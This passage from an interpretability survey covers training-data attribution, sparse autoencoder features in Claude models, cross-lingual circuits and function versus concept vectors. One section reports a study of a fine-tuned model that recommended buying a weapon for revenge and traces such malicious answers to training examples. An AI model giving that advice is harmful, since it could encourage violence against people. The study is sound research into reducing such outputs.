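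Adding one of these directions to the model's weights could change its behaviour. The direction for bulleted lists raised their frequency from 33% to 94%, and reversing it lowered the frequency to zero. A more coherent group of gradients doesn't guarantee a larger effect. The bulleted-list group had a coherence of 0.103, while the direction from the far more coherent yes/no group raised the frequency of its behaviour only from 39% to 51%.

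Gradients can also reveal skills that span the obvious categories. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) trained a model on three-digit addition and grouped the output digits by how their loss changed during training. Grouping by the overall loss separated the digit positions but missed carrying, which can occur in several positions. Splitting the change in loss along different gradient directions revealed carrying.

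Even parallel gradients do not prove that there is a shared variable. Many features can depend on the same weights, especially if the model uses superposition, so two documents could change the same weights while affecting different features.

### Tracing a feature instead of an output

Researchers can also apply the influence formula to a quantity inside the model instead of its output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) defines f as the strength of a chosen direction in the activations, such as one associated with malicious answers. The score then estimates how much each training example strengthens that direction.

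They compared this with ordinary influence functions on a fine-tuned model that had recommended buying a weapon for revenge. The model's answer also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions picked out training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The direction-based version picked out examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which have more to do with malice and less to do with the answer's wording.

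Kowal and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring examples from four fine-tuning datasets and trained again. The new models gave less malicious answers, and the direction-based scores worked better than ordinary ones. This is a causal test of the examples' effect on behaviour, which another language model rated. The researchers used the direction to choose the examples but did not report whether retraining weakened it.

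Another method, about 20 times faster, measures only how strongly each example activates the direction. It worked well on some datasets but sometimes failed completely on one made of faulty mathematics solutions. An example can activate a feature without strengthening it.

Similar work exists for image models. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) describes how Konz and colleagues traced a direction for "snakes" in an image classifier back to particular training images.

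Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed the pretraining data and then measured induction heads, the parts of attention layers that continue repeated patterns. For Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they estimated how much each document contributed to such a head during the period when it forms. They then repeated that part of training, leaving out or duplicating the most influential documents, which made up at most 10% of the total.

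Leaving the influential documents out of training delayed or weakened the induction head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Random documents had almost no effect. The influential documents included XML files, LaTeX, program code, database records and strings of nonsense, which had little in common except repetition. In the smallest model, documents chosen for one induction head also affected the others.

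This is the strongest evidence so far that distant documents build the same internal component. But an induction head is a general copying mechanism and doesn't represent a particular fact or entity. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on two sparse autoencoder features, without retraining. They traced one to LaTeX and the other to text with many line breaks, so both may simply detect a format.

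The models in the retraining experiments all ended with similar induction scores, whichever documents the researchers had removed or duplicated. The induction head still developed when the researchers masked 95% of the training examples. No small set of documents was essential, and the influential ones mainly changed how fast the head formed.

*How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) bears on this only indirectly. The researchers gave real concepts made-up names, trained models on facts about them, and located the circuit that each concept depended on, but they did not trace circuits back to documents. They also varied which concepts a model learned together, and their results show that related training data can also hinder learning. In GPT-2 Large, the average probability of the right answer was 0.575 when the model learned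 a concept alongside the most similar ones, and 0.759 alongside the least similar.

### Removing one distant cluster

The missing experiment would change one cluster of training documents and measure a feature on another. To test this for slope, researchers would first find a feature that is active on both code and geometry text. They would then retrain the model, replacing the passages that calculate slopes in code with the same amount of other code. They would also train a control model with the same number of random code passages removed instead.

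If both kinds of text train one variable, removing the slope code should weaken or delay the feature on geometry text as well, and adding more should strengthen it or make it appear earlier. If the model has separate variables, neither change should have much effect on the feature on geometry text. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with the geometry passages removed.

Researchers would have to measure the feature throughout training, because the induction heads ended up equally strong whatever the data. They would also have to remove whole clusters, because scores for single documents can mislead. *STRIDE* (2026), an attribution method, assumes that the effects of individual documents add up. That assumption fails if either cluster alone is enough to teach the rule, because removing one then has no effect unless the other is removed too. For the same reason, a feature that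 remains after the slope code is removed could still be shared.

A positive result would need a further check, because slope code might improve the model's arithmetic in general and so strengthen the geometry feature. To help rule this out, researchers could copy the feature's value from a code passage into a geometry problem and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

Retraining also makes it hard to identify the same feature in two models. Starting all versions from one checkpoint and keeping the remaining data in the same order, much as Chen and colleagues did, should reduce this problem. With their setup, researchers could also start with a version of the experiment that takes little compute, leaving out only the influential XML files and measuring how well the induction head works on LaTeX.

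## Features extracted from large models with sparse autoencoders

Most candidate concepts in large models have come from sparse autoencoders, which extract features without anyone deciding in advance what those features should represent. Some of these features look very much like concepts. But an autoencoder's training objective also affects the features it produces, so some of their properties may come from the method rather than the model.

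### What the objective rewards

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time a mid-sized commercial model from the company Anthropic. Their autoencoder rewrites an activation h as

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of dictionary entry i, and fᵢ is its strength, which can be zero or positive. Training minimises the average of

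‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

This loss is the usual sum of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, except that the penalty multiplies each feature's strength fᵢ by the length of its direction dᵢ. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and proportionally lengthening every dᵢ.

Under this objective, a feature is a direction that reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Suppose an activation consists of a single direction of length 1 with strength a. If the autoencoder assigns that direction a strength of f, the error is (a − f)² and the penalty is λf, so the best choice is f = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and any strength below 0.1 becomes zero. The objective does not measure whether the direction has a meaning or whether the model uses it.

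The researchers trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that were active at least once.

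Dictionaries also tend to lack features for rare things, because an entry for something rare hardly lowers the average error. Templeton and colleagues tested this on the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary became more likely than not to have a feature for a name when the name's frequency in the text was roughly one divided by the number of live entries. By that rule, something that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live entries. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

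### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature from this work comes from the largest dictionary, and its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test how specific the feature is, the researchers had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 passages that activated it on how well they matched that description. A grade of 0 meant the bridge was irrelevant to the passage, and a 3 meant the description cleanly identified the text. Passages with strong activations matched the description very well. The feature also activated more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks.

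Sensitivity is whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up. This was harder to measure because the researchers had no unbiased way to produce texts about a given subject. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text.

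In the steering test, fixing the feature at ten times its highest normal value made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Other researchers who tried to reproduce the results with openly available dictionaries for Llama 3.1 could extract and steer features, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, arguing that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues point out that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Both claims can be true. Suppose a feature activates with strength 1 on 90 tokens unrelated to the bridge and with strength 20 on 10 tokens about it. Only 10% of its activations concern the bridge, but those make up 200 of the 290 units of total activation, or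 69%. Whether the feature counts as specific to the bridge depends on whether weak activations affect the model's behaviour, and nobody has settled that for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

The feature does very well on the working test's criteria of breadth and invariance, since it is active for both Greek prose and a photograph. The evidence for shared causal use is weaker. Steering at ten times the normal maximum shows that later layers react to the direction, but not how much they rely on it at ordinary strengths. No one showed that this feature is the model's only encoding of the bridge. For example, the smallest dictionary has a feature for famous tourist attractions that is active on both the Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower.

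### Broken code and drawn eyes

Errors in computer programs have much less in common on the surface than passages about a bridge, most of which contain its name in some form. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt" for "right", in Python, C and Scheme. It was inactive on the same misspelling in English walking directions, so it isn't a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero, overfilled arrays and false assertions such as 1 == 2.

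Turning the feature up made the model produce an error message for a program that had no bug. When the program did have a bug, turning the feature down made the model predict the output the program would have given without the bug. This feature seems a better candidate for a concept than the bridge feature, because its examples share no word or symbol. The researchers suspect that the model has many other features for particular kinds of error.

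Another feature was active on the names of functions that perform addition. If a program defined a function called "bar" that just called another function, the feature was active on "bar" only if the other function added its inputs. When the researchers activated the feature on a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum. Most features for basic code syntax were narrower. They were active on Python and similar languages such as Java, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell.

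In Anthropic's October 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar describe similar features for drawings made of text. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active on prose about eyes in several languages, on the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters, and on the circles that represent eyes in SVG, a code for drawing shapes. The researchers had removed all comments from the drawings, so no labels identified the eyes.

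An "@" or a circle can mean almost anything, and whether the eye feature activated on one depended on what came before it. The feature needed the top two lines of the head in the keyboard drawing and the circle for the face in the SVG drawing. When the researchers moved the eyes above this context, the activation disappeared, because the model reads from top to bottom and had not yet reached the face. Changing the colour or size of the shapes usually made little difference. Some features for other parts of a face activated on the wrong shapes. In a drawing of a dog, a mouth feature activated on the red collar after the researchers moved the curves of the mouth away from the eyes. This error is useful because a red rounded shape on a face could well be a mouth.

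Steering also changed the drawings. Suppressing a "say smile" feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model draw a frowning face, and suppressing it half as strongly made it draw a straight mouth. Features that predict an upcoming word or shape worked better for steering than features that recognise one already in the text. A model may therefore have separate variables for seeing a smile and drawing one, even if each covers several formats. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting.

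### Circuits shared between languages

The features described so far were found one at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers connected features into circuits. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns a sparse dictionary for what a model's MLP layers compute. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in each language. These features activated others for largeness, and language-specific features then turned the result into a word.

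This is close to the test suggested earlier for the relation "opposite of", and the researchers also intervened on the features. They recorded the features for synonyms on an English prompt and substituted them for the features for antonyms in all three languages. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The relation, the word and the language therefore behaved as separate variables that the model could combine.

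The sharing was incomplete, though. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every prompt. The synonym features also had to be amplified to about four times their normal strength before the answer changed. The shared features for largeness had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts.

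To find out how widely languages share features, the researchers compared paragraphs with their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 60 features are active in the English version, 60 in the French and 40 in both, the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs, especially in the middle layers. By this kind of measure, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference between the models was especially large for pairs of languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

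The overlap grew with the length of the text, which makes the measure harder to interpret. Anthropic's September 2025 *Circuits Updates* examined two possible explanations. Longer texts might simply collect more stray activations, or the model might build up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. To test this, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs in English and French. When the paragraphs were translations of each other, the last sentences overlapped more than the first ones. When the paragraphs were unrelated, the last sentences overlapped less than the first ones. Stray activations would not produce that pattern, so the growth seems to come from meaning.

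Later studies found similar circuits with other methods and models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the antonym experiment in Llama 3.1 8B using individual neurons, which don't depend on a trained dictionary. Neurons that tracked the language occurred at all depths and were most common near the output. Neurons that tracked the word's meaning were in the early and middle layers, and neurons that tracked the relation were only in the middle layers. This result makes it less likely that the shared circuit is an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder.

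*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models whose training text was 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English. It scored each feature by how evenly it activated across five languages. Features in the middle layers were mostly shared across languages, while those in the first and last layers were mostly language-specific. Articles and prepositions were an exception and had largely separate circuits in each language, which makes sense because "the" and "of" have no consistent equivalent in Arabic or Chinese.

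Large models share much across languages, while Gaber and colleagues found that models trained on two languages transferred hardly any facts between them. The two results concern different things. Words such as "small" and "large" are extremely common, so a shared variable for them is useful for an enormous amount of training data, whereas an invented fact about one company is relevant to very little. Gaber and colleagues also kept translated documents out of their training text. The effect of model size is uncertain because Anthropic's main comparison was between two models, which may have differed in more than size.

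### What the method adds

The features above are the best examples from dictionaries with millions of entries. We have to ask how much the autoencoder shaped such features before taking them as a guide to what a model contains.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary. In the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, although the model was the same. A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily match the model's own variables more closely.

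The sparsity penalty also explains absorption, as when a feature for words that start with S does not activate on "short". Because "short" always starts with S, a single feature can combine the direction for the word with the direction for its first letter. This feature can reconstruct the activation by itself, without losing information and at a lower penalty than two separate features.

Absorption could make a genuine concept look like an unreliable detector. For example, an autoencoder's entry for the relation "opposite of" might not activate on "small" and "large" because that pair is common enough to have its own entry. A researcher would then conclude that the model treats this pair separately, even if the model uses one variable for every pair.

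The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting values. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starts, and only about 30% of the features recurred across runs in one large dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Anthropic reports a modest improvement from starting the entries as noisy copies of real activations, which reduced the number of active entries by about 17% and the error by about 4% in a dictionary with 524,000 features. Other researchers force every entry to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the results more reproducible. But a constraint can make runs agree on the same features even if those features are wrong.

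Thomas Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and that automated tests can score these features about as highly as those from trained models. This is probably because even an untrained transformer gives each token its own vector and passes it up through the layers, so an autoencoder can recover detectors for particular words. A feature that responds reliably to one word is therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned.

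This explanation doesn't work for the best candidates. There is no reason to expect a random network to give similar activations to the Greek and Korean names of a bridge, or to an eye in prose and a circle in SVG code. The comparison with untrained networks is therefore a reason to give more weight to whether a feature responds to the same thing across very different kinds of data, and less to how easily a person can label it. Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen features from their smallest dictionary were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons, and that 82% of those features had no close match among the neurons of earlier layers. These results show only that features differ from neurons. They don't separate what the model learned from what any network with the same architecture would produce.

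### Concepts with several dimensions

Another possible, simpler cause of splitting is that many concepts don't fit on a single direction. A tree can be small or tall, green or bare, a birch or a pine. If a model represents these variations together, an autoencoder that gives each feature a single direction needs many features to cover them.

A vision model might represent the angle of a curve as a point on a circle. A dictionary could cover the circle with twelve entries, 30 degrees apart. If only the nearest entry is active, it is at most 15 degrees off, and the remaining squared error is at most 6.7%. Two directions could instead represent every angle exactly. A researcher who counts entries would report twelve narrow detectors, even though the model has one variable, orientation.

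Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, looked for such structure in DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 entries on activations from 1.4 million images, allowing 8 active entries for each image patch. The autoencoder accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations, so it described them well.

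Different tasks used different parts of this dictionary. Depth estimation relied on three groups of entries, which matched visual cues known from neuroscience. Some of the entries used for classification were active everywhere in an image except on the object being classified. A person looking only at the patches where such an entry is active would see background and could easily miss the entry's connection with the object.

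The arrangement of the entries didn't fit the usual picture of many nearly perpendicular directions. The entries clustered more than that picture predicts, some formed pairs of opposites, and the patches of a single image lay in a connected, low-dimensional region even after the researchers removed information about position. Some of the clustering may come from their method, which forced every entry to be an average of real activations, because such averages tend to resemble one another.

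Fel, Wang and colleagues propose that concepts in this model are regions rather than directions. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, so the output lies within the region that those vectors enclose. The outputs of several heads are then added together, so a patch could be near "rabbit" in a region of animals, near "brown" in a region of colours and near "fluffy" in a region of textures. A direction has no end, so a patch could always be twice as brown, but pushing far enough in one direction leads outside a bounded region, which might explain why very strong steering often breaks a model. The proposal fits their observations, but they present it as a hypothesis.

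Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a newer method in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a 2026 post from the interpretability company Goodfire. The method divides the dictionary into blocks of several directions each, rather than assuming that each feature is a single direction. The basic version measures the overall strength of every block and keeps only the strongest few. A block allows any combination of its directions, so it can represent a position on a curve or a surface.

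The method was first tested on artificial activations made by adding up points from known shapes. It recovered the shapes much more faithfully than a sparse autoencoder, which broke them into pieces. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, one block represented arches, and moving through it led smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top. In Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, moving through another block produced pretzels with different twists and knots. The blocks also explained the models' activations better than single directions did, with a shorter description length.

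One of their examples shows how the choice of tool can affect the conclusion. InceptionV1, an older vision model, has a well-known set of neurons that each detect curves at one angle, and sparse autoencoders had seemed to find detectors missing from that set. A single block captured all of these as one continuous variable. It also contained components that repeat every 180 degrees, which explains why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and its upside-down version.

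Across 32,000 concepts in DINOv3, most blocks used between two and four effective dimensions and few used more, although each had room for 16. This is the best estimate so far of how common multidimensional concepts are, but it covers only vision, where objects vary in position and angle much more than words do. A block could also combine separate features that often occur together, such as beaches and palm trees, and counting dimensions wouldn't reveal this. Fel, Kowal and Byun describe any such method as a hypothesis about how a model arranges its representations.

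If they are right about most concepts, the eleven San Francisco features might be parts of one region, in which case the model would be more unified than it appears from its dictionary. Testing this would require checking whether later computations treat the region as a whole.

### Must everything be a feature?

Both kinds of dictionary are based on the assumption that the model's knowledge consists of separate pieces that someone could list. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls the full version of this idea the strong feature hypothesis: a complete list of features, each with a clear meaning of its own, would describe everything the model computes. Smith accepts that models represent many things as directions, but argues that the evidence for this doesn't support the stronger claim.

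Concepts have no natural unit. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and it isn't obvious whether "dog" or "greyhound" is simpler. A larger dictionary doesn't settle the question, because it may just have an entry for each combination of variables, such as "French plural". In the limit, it could have a separate entry for every example in the data, which would list the data perfectly without explaining it.

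Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter that doesn't correspond to anything in its input or output. If a model has variables like this, a researcher who labels features by looking at the texts that activate them will probably fail to understand these variables.

Smith's most important argument, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program might prefer one move because that move came out ahead in a search 200 moves deep. The preference affects the program's behaviour, and the program must record the chosen move somewhere, but no internal variable needs to contain the reason. Similarly, many small mechanisms could together make a model follow the rule for how knights move, without any of them representing the rule. Smith acknowledges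 that language models don't run an explicit search like this in a single step, so the chess program shows only what is possible.

Smith's argument weakens any claim that a model lacks a shared abstraction because a feature is missing, since a rule could govern the model's answers to very different questions without appearing in the activations. In modular addition, for example, the rule never varies, so the model needs no variable for it. The argument also implies that unified behaviour isn't enough to establish a concept in the sense used here, which requires a variable that we can read and change. It does little to weaken positive findings such as the antonym circuit, and mainly counts against the hope that a long enough list of features would be complete.

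### The same features in different models

A feature that reflects the data rather than an accident of one training run should appear in other models, and some do. Anthropic found features for drawn faces and animals in models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the antonym circuit has similar parts in Claude and Llama. These models are all transformers trained on broadly similar text, so the similarities may not extend to models that differ more.

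In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. They tested this on captioned pictures by checking whether pictures that were close together in a vision model had captions that were close together in a language model. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. If there were 1,000 pairs and each had ten neighbours, chance would give 0.01, so the match was clearly better than chance, but most of the neighbours still differed between the two models.

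Later results have been mixed. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate one text model's vectors into another's without any matching pairs, which could work only if the two spaces had much the same shape. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly for statistical reasons. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry, but items that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in others. The narrower version of the hypothesis, that models come to represent the same items as similar, has therefore held up better than the broad one.

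Two models can place the same texts near each other even if their individual features differ. For example, one might have a single San Francisco feature where the other has eleven closely related ones. A more direct way to compare features is to train a dictionary on each model, run both models on the same text and pair the features that are active in the same places. Michael Lan and colleagues did this in 2024 for several pairs of language models. The relations among the matched features were more similar across models than chance would predict, especially in the middle layers.

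Even two dictionaries trained on the same model differ, which makes matches between models hard to interpret. If only 30% of features recur when only the random initialization changes, a 25% match between two different models would be almost as good as one could expect, though 25% alone would make the models seem to have little in common. Studies of convergence therefore need to compare their results with those from dictionaries retrained on one model. They also need to compare them with results from untrained models, because two random networks that read the same text could both yield detectors for the word "bridge".

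Even perfect convergence between models would not show that each model unifies distant data. Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English. Within a single model, the embeddings of the two copies converged in this sense, but the model could not use a fact learned from one copy in the other.

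## Invariance and causal effect as separate tests

Staying the same across surface forms and driving the output are separate properties, and a representation can have either one without the other. Researchers often treat testing for them as a single test. One group measured both properties in the same models and found them mostly in different components.

### Defining and measuring invariance

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, give a formal definition. Let X be all the inputs that express one concept, such as "antonym". Let T be a set of changes that preserve the concept, such as translating the input or turning an open question into a multiple-choice one. A network f has conceptual invariance if

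f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T

Here f has to mean the network's internal encoding of the concept, not its output, because the right answer to a French question is a French word. Real networks meet the condition only approximately. A useful measure must also test specificity by checking that different concepts get different encodings.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), a larger study by the same researchers, used such a measure to test seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category (apple and fruit), cause and effect (rain and wet), translation, past tense and plural. Each relation came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French, and multiple choice in English. Every prompt gave a few solved examples and then a new word. The study used 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.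 It tested four models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

The study looked at attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, and ranked them in two ways. One ranking, by causal effect, gives function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in 2024. To find them, the researchers corrupt a prompt by pairing its answers with unrelated words, so that "hot, cold" might become "house, cold". They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts:

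effect = P(right answer | corrupted prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | corrupted prompt)

If the replacement raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.25, the head's effect is 0.20. The researchers average this effect over all the corrupted prompts and keep the heads with the largest averages.

The other ranking, by invariance, gives concept vectors. For each head, the researchers compute the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs in all. They then compare these similarities with a list that has a 1 for each pair that shares a relation and a 0 for every other pair, regardless of format:

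score = rank correlation (similarity of outputs, same relation or not)

A head that tracked only the format would score about zero. The researchers build either kind of vector by adding up the outputs of the top few heads.

### Different heads, different groupings

In all four models, the top five heads for causal effect and the top five for invariance shared no heads. The top 20 lists shared at most four. Longer lists overlapped more than chance would predict. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about ten, but the actual lists shared 28.

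The two kinds of vector also clustered differently. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, but function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular if one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Concept vectors clustered mainly by relation, although they retained some information about question format.

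Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain no linear encoding of the relation that is independent of format. The cosines don't establish this. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, with different parts perpendicular to each other. Two vectors with the same format and different relations then have a cosine of 9/10, about what the study found. Two vectors with the same relation and different formats have a cosine of only 1/10, although their relation parts are identical. Near-perpendicular vectors therefore show that the format dominates, but they could still share a relation part.

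One of the study's experiments suggests that they do. The researchers copied a head's average output on multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open questions in English. For the best head, this raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. Copying in the other direction raised it by only 0.02. In all six combinations of formats, the five heads with the largest effects included some function-vector heads but no concept-vector heads.

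Cosine similarity is a poor guide to function in other experiments too. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted vectors for 12 tasks from eight phrasings each, in six models. For the tasks that worked best, applying a vector from one phrasing to another lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between two phrasings' vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well they transferred. Different fine-tuning runs also found dissimilar vectors for the same function that had similar effects. However, all of Nadaf's phrasings were open-ended and named the task, as in "What is the antonym of", so they differ from each other much less than open-ended questions differ from multiple-choice ones.

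Changing the prompt format can also shift every vector in much the same way. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts. Average cosines between prompt formats ranged from about 0.90 to 0.98, and 71 to 75% of the change between formats lay along ten directions common to all the concepts. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing concepts would remove such a shift. This check would be easy to run on function vectors.

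### Steering towards "sweet"

To find out what the two kinds of vector do, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts. Each mixed three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, with two translations from English into French, and ended with a new English word. When the new word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave "sa", the start of the French word "salé", a probability of 49% and "sweet" a probability of 2%. The researchers then added an antonym vector from one of the three formats. The table shows which tokens gained the most, in percentage points.

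| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore carried the relation, but it also pushed the model towards French. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model start an answer like "(a)". The concept vectors pushed the model towards "sweet" in all three cases.

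In a Spanish version of the test, a concept vector from English prompts pushed the model towards "muerto" (dead) when the prompt ended with "vivo" (alive). This rules out that these concept vectors just mean "English antonym". The vector seems to specify the relation, while the prompt determines the language.

The tradeoff is that concept vectors have a smaller effect than function vectors within the original format (first row of the table). The difference is much larger when the prompt contains no examples. In that setting, the 2025 study by Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors produced antonyms about 50% of the time in the smaller Llama and 58% in the larger one, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors. Concept vectors can apparently strengthen a relation already in the prompt but can hardly introduce one.

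"Salty" is also a favourable example. The researchers used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the strength of the vectors, which they added at ten times their natural size, much as the Golden Gate Bridge feature was amplified for steering. In the 2025 study, which used a slightly different method, antonym vectors of both kinds had almost no effect when taken from multiple-choice prompts.

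The role of concept vectors in normal operation is unclear. One proposal is that their heads detect the relation and the function-vector heads then carry it out. Another is that concept vectors belong to a backup circuit that the model seldom needs. They sometimes encoded the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong, which fits both proposals. Their absence from the causal ranking suggests that they matter little, but the ranking is based on replacing one head at a time, so it could miss a variable that several heads carry together.

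### "Previous" and "next"

The 2025 study also looked for representations of "previous" and "next". Some prompts used familiar lists, such as weekdays, months and the alphabet. Others showed a row of letters or words with a star in it, and the answer was the item just before or after the star. Llama 3.1 70B got 98% of the list questions right and 62% of the others. But no head had an invariance score above 0.16 for these two concepts, compared with up to 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation. The vectors grouped by list type or by whether the items were words or letters. The researchers conclude that the models either lack these concepts or represent them badly, but they acknowledge that their method would miss a non-linear representation.

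In a later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a different shared component, an addition mechanism that Llama 3.1 8B uses for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When asked which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

To test this, the researchers copied part of an activation from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the question about August into a sum tended to produce 14. Across all such transfers from months to sums, the model gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

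Much of the computation for addition takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one MLP layer. When the researchers switched them off, accuracy fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other neurons in that layer instead, it fell only to 86%.

The two studies are compatible. The search for "next" compared attention heads and looked for a variable that represents the relation. In the arithmetic study, the shared machinery is in an MLP layer, and the variable that passes between tasks is the sum, which differs from question to question. A model that can use the same addition neurons to add 1 may not need a variable for "next". Addition can't explain every case, because finding the word after a star requires no arithmetic. The researchers also did not test questions that count backwards.

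The arithmetic study also gives an example of structure without a causal role. Llama represents the months as points on a circle, but it does not count forward by moving around that circle. The model does the addition at layer 18, and the circle for the answer appears only several layers later.

### Heads that copy meanings

Some attention heads seem to combine invariance with causal effect. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary induction heads copy the next token of a repeated passage. The researchers looked for heads that copy whole words instead, using words made of several tokens. For example, one of the models splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing".

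In their test, a list of random tokens ends with "waxwing", and the list then repeats. The researchers record a head's output just before the model should predict "w", and copy it into a prompt where the first list contains different tokens. They then give the model "w" and measure how much the copied output raises the probability of "ax". A head that copied only the next token would raise the probability of "w" but not of "ax". The heads with the highest scores also tended to attend to the last token of a word, where models usually gather the word's meaning.

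The researchers then disabled each kind of head by replacing its output with an average. Without the heads that copy whole words, the models got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. They could still translate without the heads that copy single tokens, but they failed to copy nonsense. The results were less clear in the oldest model, Pythia. After losing 32 token-copying heads, Llama 3 8B responded to a request to copy code by writing a shorter program that did the same thing.

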